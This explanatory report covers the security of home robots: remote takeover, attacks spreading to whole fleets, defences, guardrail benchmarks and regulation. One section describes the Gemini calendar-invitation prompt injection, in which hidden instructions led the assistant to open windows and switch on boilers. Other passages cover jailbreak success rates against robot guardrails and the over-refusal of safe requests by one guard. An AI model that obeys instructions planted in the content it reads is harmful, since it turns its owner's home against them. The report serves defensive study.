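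Fox News' *Robot mower flaw could open your home network* reports Makris's warning that an attacker could use the robot as a foothold on the owner's network. TechRadar says hackers could in theory scan nearby networks, but neither article says Makris tried it.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues came closer to testing this step by running their AI agent, CAI, on the computer of a Unitree G1 humanoid. The agent mapped the robot's connections and prepared attacks on Unitree's cloud. The server rejected an anonymous login attempt, and the researchers held back the remaining attacks for ethical reasons. The test shows that a robot can run an attacker's tools, but it targeted Unitree's server rather than another device in a home.

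Once inside the network, an intruder may find few obstacles. *Guardian of the HAN* (2017) describes attacks on real products, including a smart switch and a motion sensor, from within the same home area network (HAN). The attacks worked because makers tended to trust everything on that network. *Security Risks Introduced by Weak Authentication in Smart Home IoT Systems* (2025) cites several studies in which devices still relaxed their checks for local traffic.

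*From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (2026) is a study of Matter, a standard that lets smart-home products from different makers work together. The researchers copied a home's controller, and the copy could send unauthorised commands, such as those to unlock doors or disable alarms. A copied device could also report false sensor readings.

The study tested this in a simulated home with a commercial smart plug and bulb, and a lock made from a development board running open-source lock software. The devices described don't include an alarm. The attacker starts with temporary access to the home, as a guest might have, rather than with a compromised robot.

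| Step | Best demonstration |
|---|---|
| Take control of the robot over the internet | Done with a real mower at a family's home, as a test |
| Read the Wi-Fi password stored on it | Done with real mowers |
| Attack other devices in the home from the robot | No known test with a household robot |
| Unlock the door | Lock software on a development board, in a simulated home |
| Switch off the alarm | Described as a capability, with no alarm among the devices listed |

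No known published test has covered the whole path. Each step could also fail in a particular home, because the lock might not be connected or might check commands properly. If the last three steps each worked in half of all homes, all three would work in one home in eight. A burglar interested in one house would probably prefer to break in by force, but someone who controlled 10,000 robots could expect to succeed in about 1,250 homes.

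### The calendar invitation that opened a window

An intruder can skip most of that path if an AI assistant already has permission to control the home. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated this with Google's Gemini assistant, without breaking into any device.

Gemini has a central language model that directs several smaller agents, including one that reads the user's calendar and another that controls home devices through Google Home. The researchers put instructions in the title of a meeting invitation. When the user asked about upcoming events, the calendar agent read the title and passed it to the central model. The agents can't start one another, which should prevent this kind of attack. But the central model can start any of them, and it now had the planted instructions.

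The instructions took effect later, after the user sent an ordinary reply. Gemini then opened a window, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights. The delay would make it hard for the user to connect the open window with a calendar entry.

Security engineers call a program in Gemini's position a confused deputy, meaning a program that has permission to do something and is tricked into doing it by someone who doesn't. Stronger checks on the window motor wouldn't have helped, because the command came from the authorised assistant. A robot that reads its owner's calendar to give reminders and also controls the front door could have the same weakness.

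The researchers used only their own accounts and homes. They note that Google Home can also control locks, but they didn't operate a lock or an alarm. The attacker needs the victim's email address, and some calendar settings block invitations from strangers. A former partner or colleague could get past those settings more easily, because the account may already treat them as a known contact.

The paper rates 73% of the threats it analyses as high to critical, but its list has 10 of 14 (71%) in those categories. The ratings are the researchers' judgements about likelihood and harm, so the recorded demonstrations are better evidence than the percentages.

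Nassi and colleagues reported the problem to Google on 22 February 2025. Google says that it then added confirmations for sensitive actions and better detection of planted instructions, and that all users had these protections before the findings became public. A confirmation can stop a misled assistant from opening a door. But if the robot asks for the confirmation, an intruder with root access could supply the answer.

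### Criminals behind the router

The best evidence that criminals attack devices inside real homes comes from TV boxes. Kimwolf, a botnet (a group of compromised machines under common control), had infected more than two million devices by January 2026, according to Krebs on Security's *The Kimwolf Botnet is Stalking Your Local Network* (2026). About two-thirds were Android TV boxes with no built-in security.

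Kimwolf spread through residential proxies, services that let customers send internet traffic through other people's home connections. Some apps and cheap TV boxes contain proxy software that their owners don't know about. Benjamin Brundage, who founded the security company Synthient, found that many proxy services failed to stop customers from reaching devices on those home networks. Kimwolf's operators used this access to infect devices whose makers had left a debugging service open. The router didn't stop them because their connection started inside the home.

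Some of these infections hit the device the attackers were already using as a proxy, rather than spreading to another one. Brundage warned that attackers could send requests to "the current device or a device on the local network". Techzine's *Kimwolf botnet affects 2 million Android devices* reports that one address used in the attacks pointed back to the device running the proxy software.

The Hacker News' *Researchers Null-Route Over 550 Kimwolf and Aisuru Botnet Command Servers* (2026) describes how other attackers rent access to an infected device and scan its local network for more devices to infect. Neither report gives the number of the two million infections that happened this way, so it is unclear how often criminals succeed in spreading to other devices in a home.

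The reports on Kimwolf name TV boxes and digital photo frames but no robots, though Hookii's mower had a similar open debugging service. Attackers can also move from another device to a robot. According to Which?, the Enabot Ebo Air came with a default administrator password that an attacker on the home Wi-Fi could use, a flaw Enabot has fixed. An attacker might therefore use a $40 TV box to get into a $20,000 humanoid if the humanoid trusts other devices on the network.

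Kimwolf's operators made money by selling internet bandwidth, installing apps and flooding websites with traffic. They could do all of this without knowing whose home a device was in. Their success shows that many devices behind home routers are open to attack, but not that criminals want to unlock doors.

### When many homes fail together

A shared server can make robots in many homes fail at the same time. In another invented example, 1,000 people in one city have care robots, and each robot has a 1% chance of being compromised each year. The city's emergency carers can look after 30 people whose robots have failed.

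If 1,000 robots each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and they fail independently, about 10 will fail in an average year. The chance of more than 30 failures is less than one in a million. If the only risk is instead a break-in at the maker's server that compromises every robot, and this also has a 1% yearly chance, the average is still 10 failures a year. But on average there are no failures in 99 years out of 100, and 1,000 in the remaining year. The risk to each person is the same, but the emergency service can't cope when all the robots fail together.

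A maker's safety record can hide this difference. Even with the shared server, the chance of going ten years without a break-in is about 90%. With independent robots, the city would have seen about 100 failures by then and had reason to prepare.

Flaws at several makers could have affected many homes in this way. In September 2026 researchers disclosed 14 flaws in the services of the mower maker Mammotion. *Des tondeuses Mammotion pouvaient être piratées à distance* (Olivier, 2026) reports that they could have exposed about 337,000 accounts and that some allowed remote control of a mower. *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk* (Mirchandani, 2026) says that the Shark flaw affected millions of devices. That may be true worldwide, but the published count of about 674,000 covers only one region.

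An attack through a server doesn't depend on how close together the robots are, unlike a Bluetooth worm such as the one researchers predicted for Unitree's robots. A secret shared by many robots can also make an attack possible regardless of distance. According to *CVE-2026-7413*, a record from AHA!, the security group that helped Makris disclose the Yarbo flaws, these flaws together allowed "fleet-wide compromise". Makris reported about 6,000 affected robots, according to Fox News, while TechRadar mentions a live map of more than 11,000 devices.

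Yarbo has promised to give each robot its own login details, so that one compromised robot no longer endangers the whole fleet. Fox News reports that the company says it has already retired the old shared root passwords. This is an improvement, but it may not remove every way to compromise many robots at once. Yarbo plans a central service that calculates each robot's password from its identity, and depending on the design, someone who broke into that service might be able to work out all the passwords. Yarbo also told The Verge's readers little to reassure them about its own access, which TechRadar reports it restricted but didn't remove.

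A secret shared by a fleet of robots doesn't always let an attacker control them all. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that several G1 robots encrypted their configuration files with the same key, and concluded that "compromising one device exposes the entire fleet". That overstates the risk from this key, because the researchers had only partly broken a second layer of protection, and reading a robot's settings doesn't let an attacker move its arms. The keys for the Bluetooth setup channel were more dangerous because they helped an attacker get root access.

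In the worst case, the device's maker is the attacker. *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that Google and its partners dismantled a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes in November 2026. Google and other experts concluded that the manufacturer, Videostrong, had installed the malicious software and sold access to criminals. Experts involved expected the operation to cut the botnet off from more than 10 million other compromised systems, including Android-based healthcare devices. The boxes aren't robots, but a robot owner would have the same problem if the company they relied on for security had installed the malicious software.

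Even a good response to an attack can affect every home with that robot at once. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* advises companies to plan for taking a whole fleet of robots offline. The advice is sensible, although Recorded Future sells security intelligence and its example of 100 hijacked factory robots is fictional. A factory can pay to bring back human workers. If a maker had to shut down 10,000 care robots overnight, their owners would all need help the next morning, and there might not be enough carers.

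### When one robot is safer than many devices

One argument for using a single robot is that a household may maintain one system well but neglect several. A smart lock, a heating controller and two alarms could come from four makers, one of them out of business, and few families install every update. A robot from a competent maker might be much less likely to be compromised than any of these devices.

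Suppose four neglected devices each have a 5% yearly chance of being compromised, while a well-maintained robot that does all four jobs has a 0.5% chance. With the separate devices, the chance that at least one is compromised in a year is 18.5%. All four would be compromised in about one home in 160,000, while the robot would be compromised in one in 200. Losing all four jobs at once is therefore 800 times likelier with the robot, but the average number of compromised jobs falls from 0.2 to 0.02 a year. On these figures, the robot is the better choice unless losing all four jobs at once is more than about 40 times as harmful as losing one.

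Separate devices no longer act as backups if they trust one another so much that a break-in at any one opens the others. If four such devices each had a 1% chance of being broken into in a year, all four would fail together in 3.9% of homes a year, compared with 1% for the robot. The studies of local trust suggest that some homes are closer to this than to the independent devices in the first calculation, so merely owning separate devices isn't much protection.

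Central maintenance can also work quickly. Google could protect every Gemini user without asking them to do anything, and SharkNinja did the same for owners of its vacuums. Owners of TV boxes infected by Kimwolf had to wipe or destroy them, according to Techzine. Yarbo's owners had less to do, but those who had kept their mowers offline for safety had to reconnect them to receive the update.

But the advantage lasts only as long as the maker maintains the robot. SharkNinja, for example, took months to make its simple repair. If a maker supports a robot for three years and the family keeps it for ten, the robot is unsupported for seven of those years. And if the maker is dishonest, as Videostrong allegedly was, frequent updates give it more opportunities to do harm.

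The robot also has to replace weak devices, not just control them, because adding a well-maintained robot doesn't fix the flaws in an old lock that stays on the network. The case for letting the robot take over is stronger for jobs whose loss would only be inconvenient, such as setting the heating on a mild day, closing the curtains and playing music.

For someone who lives alone and can't get up after a fall, losing the heating controls might mean an uncomfortable evening, but losing every way to call for help could be fatal. The second harm can easily be more than 40 times as great as the first. One robot could still be the right choice for this person, but only if they also have a way to call for help that works when the robot, its maker's server and the home network have all failed.

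## What would limit the harm a compromised robot can do?

A way to call for help that works without the robot makes a compromised robot much less dangerous, though it doesn't keep intruders out. *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (Colledanchise, 2021) sorts defences into prevention, detection and mitigation (limiting the damage). Most of the published test results concern software that checks an AI's plans. The case for the other measures rests mainly on engineering reasoning and on what went wrong in robots that lacked them.

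### Keys and ownership checks

If every robot has its own secret key, a thief who extracts one can impersonate only that robot. The maker can also cancel that key without disconnecting other robots. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite the login shared by Hookii's mowers to show why each device needs its own.

Yarbo says it has removed the shared connection credentials from its mowers' firmware. According to the company, each mower now uses its own certificate to obtain short-lived credentials, and the app's permissions depend on who has signed in. No independent test of the new system appears to exist.

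A separate key isn't enough, as the Shark vacuums showed. The server also has to check that the sender of every command or data request is authorised to use that particular robot.

Both the server and the robot should check commands, so that one mistake on the server doesn't expose every home. Each command can carry a digital signature, which proves who sent it, and a number that the robot accepts only once. Without the number, someone who records a genuine command can send it again. The HOBOT window cleaner obeyed identical commands repeatedly when Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested it.

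These checks slow remote help, because a technician has to wait for the owner to approve each session. They can also lock owners out of their robots, for example when a man with dementia forgets his password. His daughter could hold a recovery account, but an abusive relative could use the same arrangement against him.

### Signed updates

A signature also lets a robot check who made an update. The maker signs the update with a private key that never leaves the company, and the robot checks the signature with a matching public key. Someone who takes the robot apart finds only the public key, which can't be used to sign updates.

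Some makers have relied on weaker checks. The Hypershell exoskeleton used a checksum, a short number calculated from the update file. A checksum reveals accidental damage, but anyone who alters the file can calculate a new one. Unitree instead encrypted its updates, which is meant to hide their contents. According to NVD, outsiders can get Unitree's key, so the encryption can't prove who wrote an update.

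Signing lets the maker decide what software runs on the robot. If the company closes, owners can't install a replacement service unless the company has left them a way to do it. Signing also doesn't stop an employee with access to the private key from signing malicious software, though requiring two people to approve each release would help.

Colledanchise suggests that it may be wise to limit how fast updates go out. Sending each one to 1% of robots first would expose fewer homes to a bad update, but it would delay good updates for the other 99%.

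### Less data and narrower permissions

A robot that processes speech and pictures on its own computer, unlike Eiliko, doesn't have to send them anywhere, so a break-in at the maker exposes less. But it also has to delete them. The Hookii mower stored more than 8.4 GB of logs and 456 MB of 3D maps of its owner's property, which anyone with root access could read.

Onboard processing needs a more expensive computer that drains the battery faster, and a model small enough to run on it may be less capable. Onboard processing also can't protect a video call with a relative, since the pictures have to leave the house.

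Limiting permissions matters more when the robot can unlock the front door. The robot could have permission to unlock it only between 10:00 and 10:15, about 1% of the day, to let a nurse in. The lock has to enforce these times, because an attacker with root access to the robot could change a timer stored there. The attacker could still unlock the door during those 15 minutes, but anyone entering then would risk meeting the nurse.

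The robot could have permission to give medicine reminders but not to change the schedule. A nurse or pharmacist would change it through a separate account. A dispenser that opens one compartment a day and keeps its own count would limit the damage from a false reminder. A carer would still need a way to release an urgent dose.

Every approval a robot needs is a burden on the person who has to give it. A tired person asked to confirm ten things a day will probably start agreeing without listening, and someone with dementia may be unable to judge the request. Many smart locks already offer temporary codes, but no published test appears to show how well expiring permissions limit the harm a compromised home robot can do.

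### A stop that stays stopped

An emergency stop is of little use if an intruder can cancel it. Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026) reports that an attacker could re-arm a Yarbo mower after someone pressed its emergency stop. Andreas Makris, who found the flaws, demonstrated his control by having his own mower run him over.

In a safer design, the button opens a switch in the motors' power supply, and the switch stays open until someone resets it at the robot. The main computer can detect that the motors are off but has no connection that could turn them back on. This works well for a mower, but a humanoid would fall, so it would need a separate safety controller to lower it into a stable position before cutting the power. That controller would need its own sensors, since an intruder who had taken over the main computer could use it to send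 false readings. No published test appears to show a home humanoid lowering itself safely while under attack.

A weak motor or a slipping clutch limits force whatever the software does, but it also leaves the robot with less strength for its work. If each arm could push with at most 140 N, the factory limit for sustained pressure on the chest, two arms couldn't lift a 60 kg man, who weighs about 590 N. A care robot could keep the low limit for chores and allow more force only while a carer holds down a switch wired to the motors. But it then couldn't lift people who live alone, for whom a lifting robot would be most useful.

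Colledanchise also proposes protective behaviours that override users' requests and that users can't edit. For example, a robot might stop when it overheats, whatever task it is doing. This guards against careless or malicious users, but an intruder with root access could remove a rule that exists only in software.

### Switches for the camera, radio and motors

A physical switch that cuts power to the camera is more trustworthy than a software-controlled warning, such as the Spykee's login chime. Denning and colleagues add that a sound might not alert someone with impaired hearing. A light on the camera's own power supply would be a better warning, because software couldn't turn it off while the camera was running.

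Separate switches let someone turn off the camera while washing but keep the fall alarm on. Without its camera, the robot may bump into them, so the camera switch should also stop the wheels. Turning off the radio blocks remote intruders, but it also blocks remote helpers. A frail person may be unable to reach the switch or may forget to turn the radio back on. These are reasonable design ideas, but nobody appears to have tested them in homes where people depend on a robot.

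### RoboGuard and RoboSafe

Hardware limits won't stop a robot from switching on a microwave with a fork inside. To catch dangerous actions like this, researchers have built programs called guards that check what a robot's AI plans to do.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard called RoboGuard. Its designer writes general rules, such as not harming anyone. A separate language model combines these rules with the robot's current map of places and objects, and writes precise conditions in temporal logic, a notation for what must always, eventually or never happen. One condition might be that the robot never goes where a person is standing. This model doesn't receive the user's request, so the request can't influence the conditions. An ordinary program then checks the robot's plan against the conditions and replaces the plan if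 it breaks any of them.

The researchers prove that the final plan always meets the conditions, but the proof doesn't cover whether the language model wrote the right conditions. Some of the failures occurred when the model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool.

Researchers tested RoboGuard against a jailbreaking program, which rewrites a harmful request until the robot's AI accepts it. In simulation, these attacks succeeded 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. Attackers who could see RoboGuard's internal workings succeeded 5.2% of the time. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard blocked all 35 harmful requests and allowed all 10 safe ones. Zero failures in 35 attempts is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 8%, and the uncertainty is even larger because the 35 requests were rewordings of only seven.

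RoboGuard depends on a correct map. In one demonstration, it placed no limits on the robot until the robot had detected a person. An intruder who could delete people from the map might therefore keep RoboGuard from protecting them. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly compromised map would cause failures.

*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guard that checks each action just before the robot performs it. The guard compares the scene with a memory of earlier dangers and writes a short test in code, for example to check whether the robot is holding something sharp. It also tracks recent actions, so it can make the robot turn off a stove the robot left on.

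In tests by its developers, the RoboSafe guard cut the share of dangerous tasks the robot carried out from 84.1% to 4.8%. The robot still completed 89% of safe tasks, compared with 96% without the guard. When the danger developed over several steps, only 37% of the robot's plans were safe, up from 10%. In two demonstrations with a small real arm, the guard stopped the arm after it had picked up a knife or a wooden cube but before it did anything dangerous with the object.

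### An independent test of six guards

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested RoboGuard, RoboSafe and four other guards in the same household simulator. The tests used 300 harmful requests, disguised in five ways, and 300 safe ones. The table gives the results when the AI model DeepSeek-V3.2 planned the robot's actions. For Llama Guard and EMBGuard, it shows the versions that check only the text of a request.

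| Guard | How it decides | Attacks it acted on | Attacks that caused harm | Safe requests it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 41.9% | |
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules for each action | 20.1% | 31.6% | 3.7% |
| MADRA | Several AI agents debate the request | 52.1% | 24.6% | 5.7% |
| RoboGuard | Logical conditions for the whole plan | 7.3% | 23.7% | 3.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | A model trained to spot unsafe requests | 59.7% | 17.7% | 2.7% |
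| EMBGuard | A model trained to spot unsafe requests | 67.9% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| RoboSafe | A new test in code for each action | 77.5% | 15.1% | 74.9% |

RoboSafe allowed the least harm, but it stopped safe requests almost as often as attacks. Refusing 77.5% of all requests at random would have reduced harm to about 9%, lower than with RoboSafe. With GPT-4o as the planner, harm under RoboSafe fell to 5.8%, but it stopped 91% of safe requests, and the robot completed only 11% of safe tasks, down from 65%.

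These results are far worse than the 89% that RoboSafe reported. Both teams took their tasks from the SafeAgentBench collection, so the choice of tasks doesn't explain the gap. They used different planning programs, and the guard's settings may have differed too. Relying on the 89% figure would be unwise until someone runs both set-ups side by side.

RoboGuard also did worse on Wang and colleagues' requests than in its developers' tests. The developers tested seven kinds of behaviour, such as blocking an exit or colliding with a person, while the requests covered ten kinds of household danger, including fire, electric shock and poisoning.

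The figures reported for RoboGuard conflict, because a guard that acted on only 7.3% of attacks couldn't have reduced harm by 18 percentage points. Wang and colleagues attribute the reduction to its ability to replace bad plans, so they may have counted an attack as missed when RoboGuard rewrote the plan and let the new one run.

Llama Guard looks like the best compromise in the table. In a home that makes 20 safe requests a day, it would wrongly refuse about one every two days, compared with 15 a day for RoboSafe. But more than one attack in six still caused harm, and the harm rate rose to 24.6% when Llama Guard was also given the camera picture. Wang and colleagues suggest that a mostly harmless household scene makes the model less sensitive to the warning signs in the text.

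Guards also take time. With GPT-4o as the planner, RoboSafe's own checks added 22.8 seconds to a safe task and RoboGuard's added 7.6 seconds, while Llama Guard and EMBGuard each took less than one second. A robot shouldn't delay a call for help by 23 seconds to check whether it is safe.

Many other guards have had less testing. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists PROTEA, LogicGuard and RoVer as tested only in simulation, and SafeGate as tested both in simulation and on a real robot.

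### Filters that correct movements

A safety filter can catch a dangerous movement even when the plan looks harmless. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses sensor data to keep the whole robot away from obstacles. It treats anything the robot is holding as part of its arm, so a robot carrying a knife also has to keep the blade clear. In simulation, the filter raised the share of runs without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%, though about one run in 11 still ended in a collision. The robot also completed more of its tasks. The researchers also ran the filter on a real Franka arm while people got in its way.

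A less obvious drawback of filters, according to *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), is that their corrections can push a VLA outside the behaviour it learned in training. The arm ends up in an unfamiliar position, and the model may be unable to continue. To remedy this, the paper proposes training the model on more varied demonstrations.

Plan checkers and movement filters are most useful against a misled AI, since an intruder with root access may be able to switch them off.

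### Noticing a compromise, and help that doesn't depend on it

Two defences are still proposals. Colledanchise suggests monitors that compare what a robot does with what it should be doing, such as a timer that raises an alarm if the robot hasn't reached its destination in time. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues suggest AI models that learn a robot's normal behaviour and share warnings across a fleet.

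False alarms would be a serious problem for such monitors. If a robot had a 1% chance of being compromised each year and its monitor gave one false alarm a month, there would be 1,200 false alarms for every real compromise, and few families would investigate them all.

A separate alarm and regular human contact help even if nobody notices that the robot has been compromised. The alarm needs its own battery and phone connection, because a pendant that uses the robot's router stops working when the router does. If a neighbour phones every morning and visits when nobody answers, a fall will rarely go unnoticed for much more than a day, whatever the robot reports. The alarm has a monthly fee, and the calls and visits take some of the neighbour's time. The alarm works only if the person uses it, and many people in the Cambridge study of falls didn't.

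### Which measures work against which attacks

The table compares the measures against four ways a robot could be compromised. The entries for plan checkers are based on comparative test results, and the rest are inferred from how each measure works.

| Measure | Cloud flaw | Nearby radio | Misled AI | Malicious insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate key for every robot | Keeps one stolen key from opening the fleet | Same, if the radio link uses it | No help | No help if the insider manages the keys |
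| Ownership check on every command | Blocks strangers | Blocks strangers, if the robot also checks | No help | Helps if staff need the owner's approval |
| Signed updates | Block false updates | Block false updates | Block a swapped model, but not a misleading note | No help if the insider can sign |
| Onboard processing | Leaves less data to steal | No help | No help | Lets staff see less |
| Narrow, expiring permissions | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Limit the damage |
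| Hardware force limit and stop circuit | Limit injuries | Limit injuries | Limit injuries | Limit injuries, unless the insider alters the hardware |
| Plan checker | Little help against root access | Little help against root access | Reduces harm | No help if the insider can change it |
| Physical switches | Work while off | Work while off | Work while off | Work while off, unless the insider alters them |
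| Independent alarm and human contact | Limit harm from missed care | Same | Same | Same |

Insiders are the hardest to stop because many of the measures rely on the maker's staff. Repairers are insiders too. Colledanchise imagines one who attaches hidden electronics to a domestic robot's camera while repairing its arm.

### Before buying a robot

Buyers can ask whether each robot has its own key, who can connect to it remotely, what still works without the internet, and how long the maker will provide security updates, a period some laws now regulate. A vague answer is a reason to be careful about giving the robot a job that someone's safety depends on, though it doesn't prove the robot has a flaw.

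Denning and colleagues suggested that consumer magazines could grade robots' security, much as they rate car safety. Surve and colleagues have scored three humanoids, Pepper, Digit and the G1 EDU, by matching 35 defences against 39 known attacks. The scores ranged from 39.9% to 79.5%. Such scores can't reflect undiscovered flaws, and Olivier Laflamme later broke into the G1 EDU.

A family or care provider can also run two tests during a trial period. With everyone well away from the robot and any blades removed, they can press the emergency stop and try to restart the robot from the app. If it restarts, the stop offers little protection against an intruder. They can then switch off the robot and the router and check that the separate alarm still reaches a person. These tests show how the household's own equipment behaves, but they won't find hidden flaws.

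### While using it

Most security advice for daily use is conventional, such as using a unique password, turning on two-step login, installing updates, and giving each carer a separate account that the family removes when the carer leaves. These steps are sensible and take little effort, but they don't protect against flaws in the manufacturer's cloud service.

Many people also recommend putting a robot on a guest network. This normally keeps the robot from reaching computers and locks on the main network, which may stop an intruder from getting from the robot to those devices. It doesn't fix security flaws in the maker's cloud service, block Bluetooth, hide the robot's location, or prevent the robot from filming and moving. The Hookii mower also has its own mobile connection, which bypasses the home network. No published test appears to measure how often a guest network stops a compromised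 robot from reaching other devices.

If a robot can work offline, it is safer to keep it offline except for brief connections to install updates. Yarbo told owners that they could do this without losing their warranty.

Some precautions don't involve the robot's software. A closed door keeps a vacuum out of the bedroom at night. A pharmacist can pack tablets by the day. If the robot reports a death or a cancelled visit, or asks for money, the person can phone a relative using a number written on paper.

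### After a suspected compromise

If a compromised robot is supporting or lifting someone, a helper should take the person's weight before anyone cuts the power. Otherwise, people should move away from the robot and switch it off. In the Ecovacs attacks, unplugging a vacuum stopped the abuse, but resetting one didn't. Turning off the router may not disconnect a robot that has its own mobile connection.

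Someone then has to take over the robot's jobs immediately. They should compare its medicine schedule with the prescription, check the doors, and ask the person in its care what it has told them recently. It is safest to change the Wi-Fi and account passwords from a different device. The maker should cancel the robot's key. If the suspect is a partner or relative, whoever is helping should get specialist advice before removing the suspect's access, because losing it may alert the suspect and put the person in the robot's care in more danger.

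It is better to record what happened before resetting the robot, since a reset can destroy evidence. A reset may also fail to remove a hidden program or the owner's Wi-Fi password. If the maker can't confirm that it has replaced all the software, a care provider has good reason not to return the robot to a frail person. This advice is also based on convention, and no trial appears to have compared ways of recovering from an attack on a care robot.

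A care provider with many robots needs a paper list of what each client relies on their robot to do. If the whole fleet has to go offline, staff can start with the people who can't get out of bed or call for help without a robot.

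## What do laws and standards require of the makers?

Families can take some precautions, such as closing a bedroom door or paying for a second alarm, but only the maker can give each robot its own cryptographic key or wire its emergency stop properly. How much the maker must do depends on where and when it sells the robot. One hypothetical example is a 30 kg humanoid that depends on its maker's servers and reminds an 82-year-old woman to take her medicine. It goes on sale in the EU, the UK and the US in February 2027.

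| Rule | Applies from | Effect on this robot |
|---|---|---|
| EU radio equipment security rules | 1 August 2025 | Must protect networks and personal data |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | 11 September 2026 | Maker must report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Products put on sale after 9 December 2026 | Maker must compensate people whom a defect injures, including a security defect |
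| EU Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Interference must not create a hazard |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, product duties | 11 December 2027 | Secure design and updates; not required of units sold before then |
| UK connected-product rules | 29 April 2024 | No shared default password; maker must publish how long updates will last |
| US medical-device security law | 29 March 2023 | Applies only if the robot counts as a medical device |
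| US restriction on foreign-produced robots | 28 July 2026 | New foreign-produced models need special approval |
| US Cyber Trust Mark | Not yet in use | Voluntary label |

### Flaw reports and secure design in the EU

The radio equipment rules took effect a year later than first planned. They require a connected robot to protect the network and users' data, and to guard against fraud if people can send money through it. They don't cover dangerous movements by the robot.

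The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is broader. It covers products that connect to another device or a network, and most of its duties start on 11 December 2027, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The reporting duty started on 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). A maker that learns of an exploited flaw has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice, and must also inform the affected users.

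Most of the flaws described earlier would probably not have triggered this duty. A flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor used it without the owner's permission. Sammy Azdoufal gained access to thousands of DJI vacuums without malice, and the researcher who broke into Shark vacuums used his own.

From December 2027, the EU Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to sell products without known exploitable flaws, control who has access to them, collect only necessary data and repair new flaws without delay. SharkNinja's 134 days would be hard to defend under the repair requirement. Bright Defense's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 2026 Reporting Deadline* notes that the law also covers remote data processing. This matters for home robots because the missing ownership checks at DJI and SharkNinja were on servers.

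Some products may need an outside assessment before sale, according to Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel*. The CRA's list of "important" products includes smart locks, baby monitors and connected toys that talk. Makers can assess these products themselves only if they fully follow recognised standards. Humanoids aren't on the list, and a product's core function decides its category. A humanoid that talks, films and opens doors could therefore face a lighter check than a talking toy if its maker successfully presents it as a general helper.

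### Interference as a safety hazard

The Machinery Regulation matters most for physical injury because it treats tampering as a safety problem. Connecting another device to the robot, directly or remotely, must not create a hazardous situation. The maker must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and deliberate corruption, and the robot must record evidence of tampering. Its control system must withstand attacks the maker could reasonably foresee.

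If an intruder with root access can delete a robot's force limit, the robot probably doesn't meet these requirements. But the regulation doesn't specify how skilled or persistent an attacker the robot must resist. Olivier Laflamme took about three months and used several flaws to break into Unitree's G1 EDU. A maker might argue that nobody could have foreseen such an attack, but that argument gets weaker as researchers publish more of them.

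A European standard, EN 50742, should supply the detail for the rules on tampering. IBF Solutions warned that makers would struggle to comply in time because the standard was late. In CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), industry associations also worried that authorities would interpret the requirements differently. Industry representatives wanted to postpone the rules to 11 December 2027, so that makers could prepare for them and the CRA together. Their case was reasonable, because a maker may now have to assess the same robot twice within eleven months. But the delay would have let makers sell robots without these protections for almost another year.

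The EU's Machinery Regulation will still apply from 20 January 2027, according to Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*. The original text gave 14 January, but a correction changed the date. Under an EU law that took effect on 27 July 2026, requirements for AI in machines will come mainly through machinery law instead of directly from the EU's AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Until the specific standards exist, makers still have to carry out a risk assessment based on current technical standards, according to Taylor Wessing (2026).

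An outside body has to assess a machine if any of its safety functions relies on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether this includes a person-detection model that stops learning before the robot leaves the factory. Baker McKenzie (2025) expects outside assessments to raise costs for some makers, while makers of lower-risk machines can still assess their own.

The regulation also excludes domestic household appliances that the EU's radio or low-voltage rules cover. It therefore probably doesn't cover a Wi-Fi vacuum, even though a vacuum can trip someone. It probably covers a robot mower, because the European Commission's guide to the previous law treated electric garden tools as machinery. It probably also covers a humanoid that helps a person, but a maker could try to argue that a robot sold for laundry and dishes is an appliance. No court is known to have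 ruled on this question.

### Passwords and promises in the UK

The UK law has three main requirements. Passwords must be unique to each product or chosen by the user. The maker must also tell people how to report security flaws and publish the minimum period for which it will supply security updates. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The law appears to forbid a root password shared by every mower, like Yarbo's. But the law's definition of a password leaves out cryptographic keys, so it probably wouldn't have prevented Unitree's shared Bluetooth keys. It also doesn't require a server to check who owns a robot. The EU's Machinery Regulation applies in Northern Ireland, as a Northern Ireland Assembly document explains, but not in the rest of the UK. A humanoid sold in Belfast will have to meet requirements on tampering that won't apply to one sold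 in Liverpool.

### A voluntary label in the US

The US has no general federal security standard for home robots. California has required "reasonable" security features in connected devices since 2020, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead customers about security.

The Cyber Trust Mark is meant to help buyers compare products. Its label will carry a code linking to information such as how long the product will receive security support. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) paused the programme in June 2025 over the lead administrator's links to China, and that company withdrew in December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026). A replacement took over in April 2026. One FCC commissioner hopes labelled products will reach shoppers within a year, according to DiMolfetta's *FCC commissioner hopes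 Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year* (2026).

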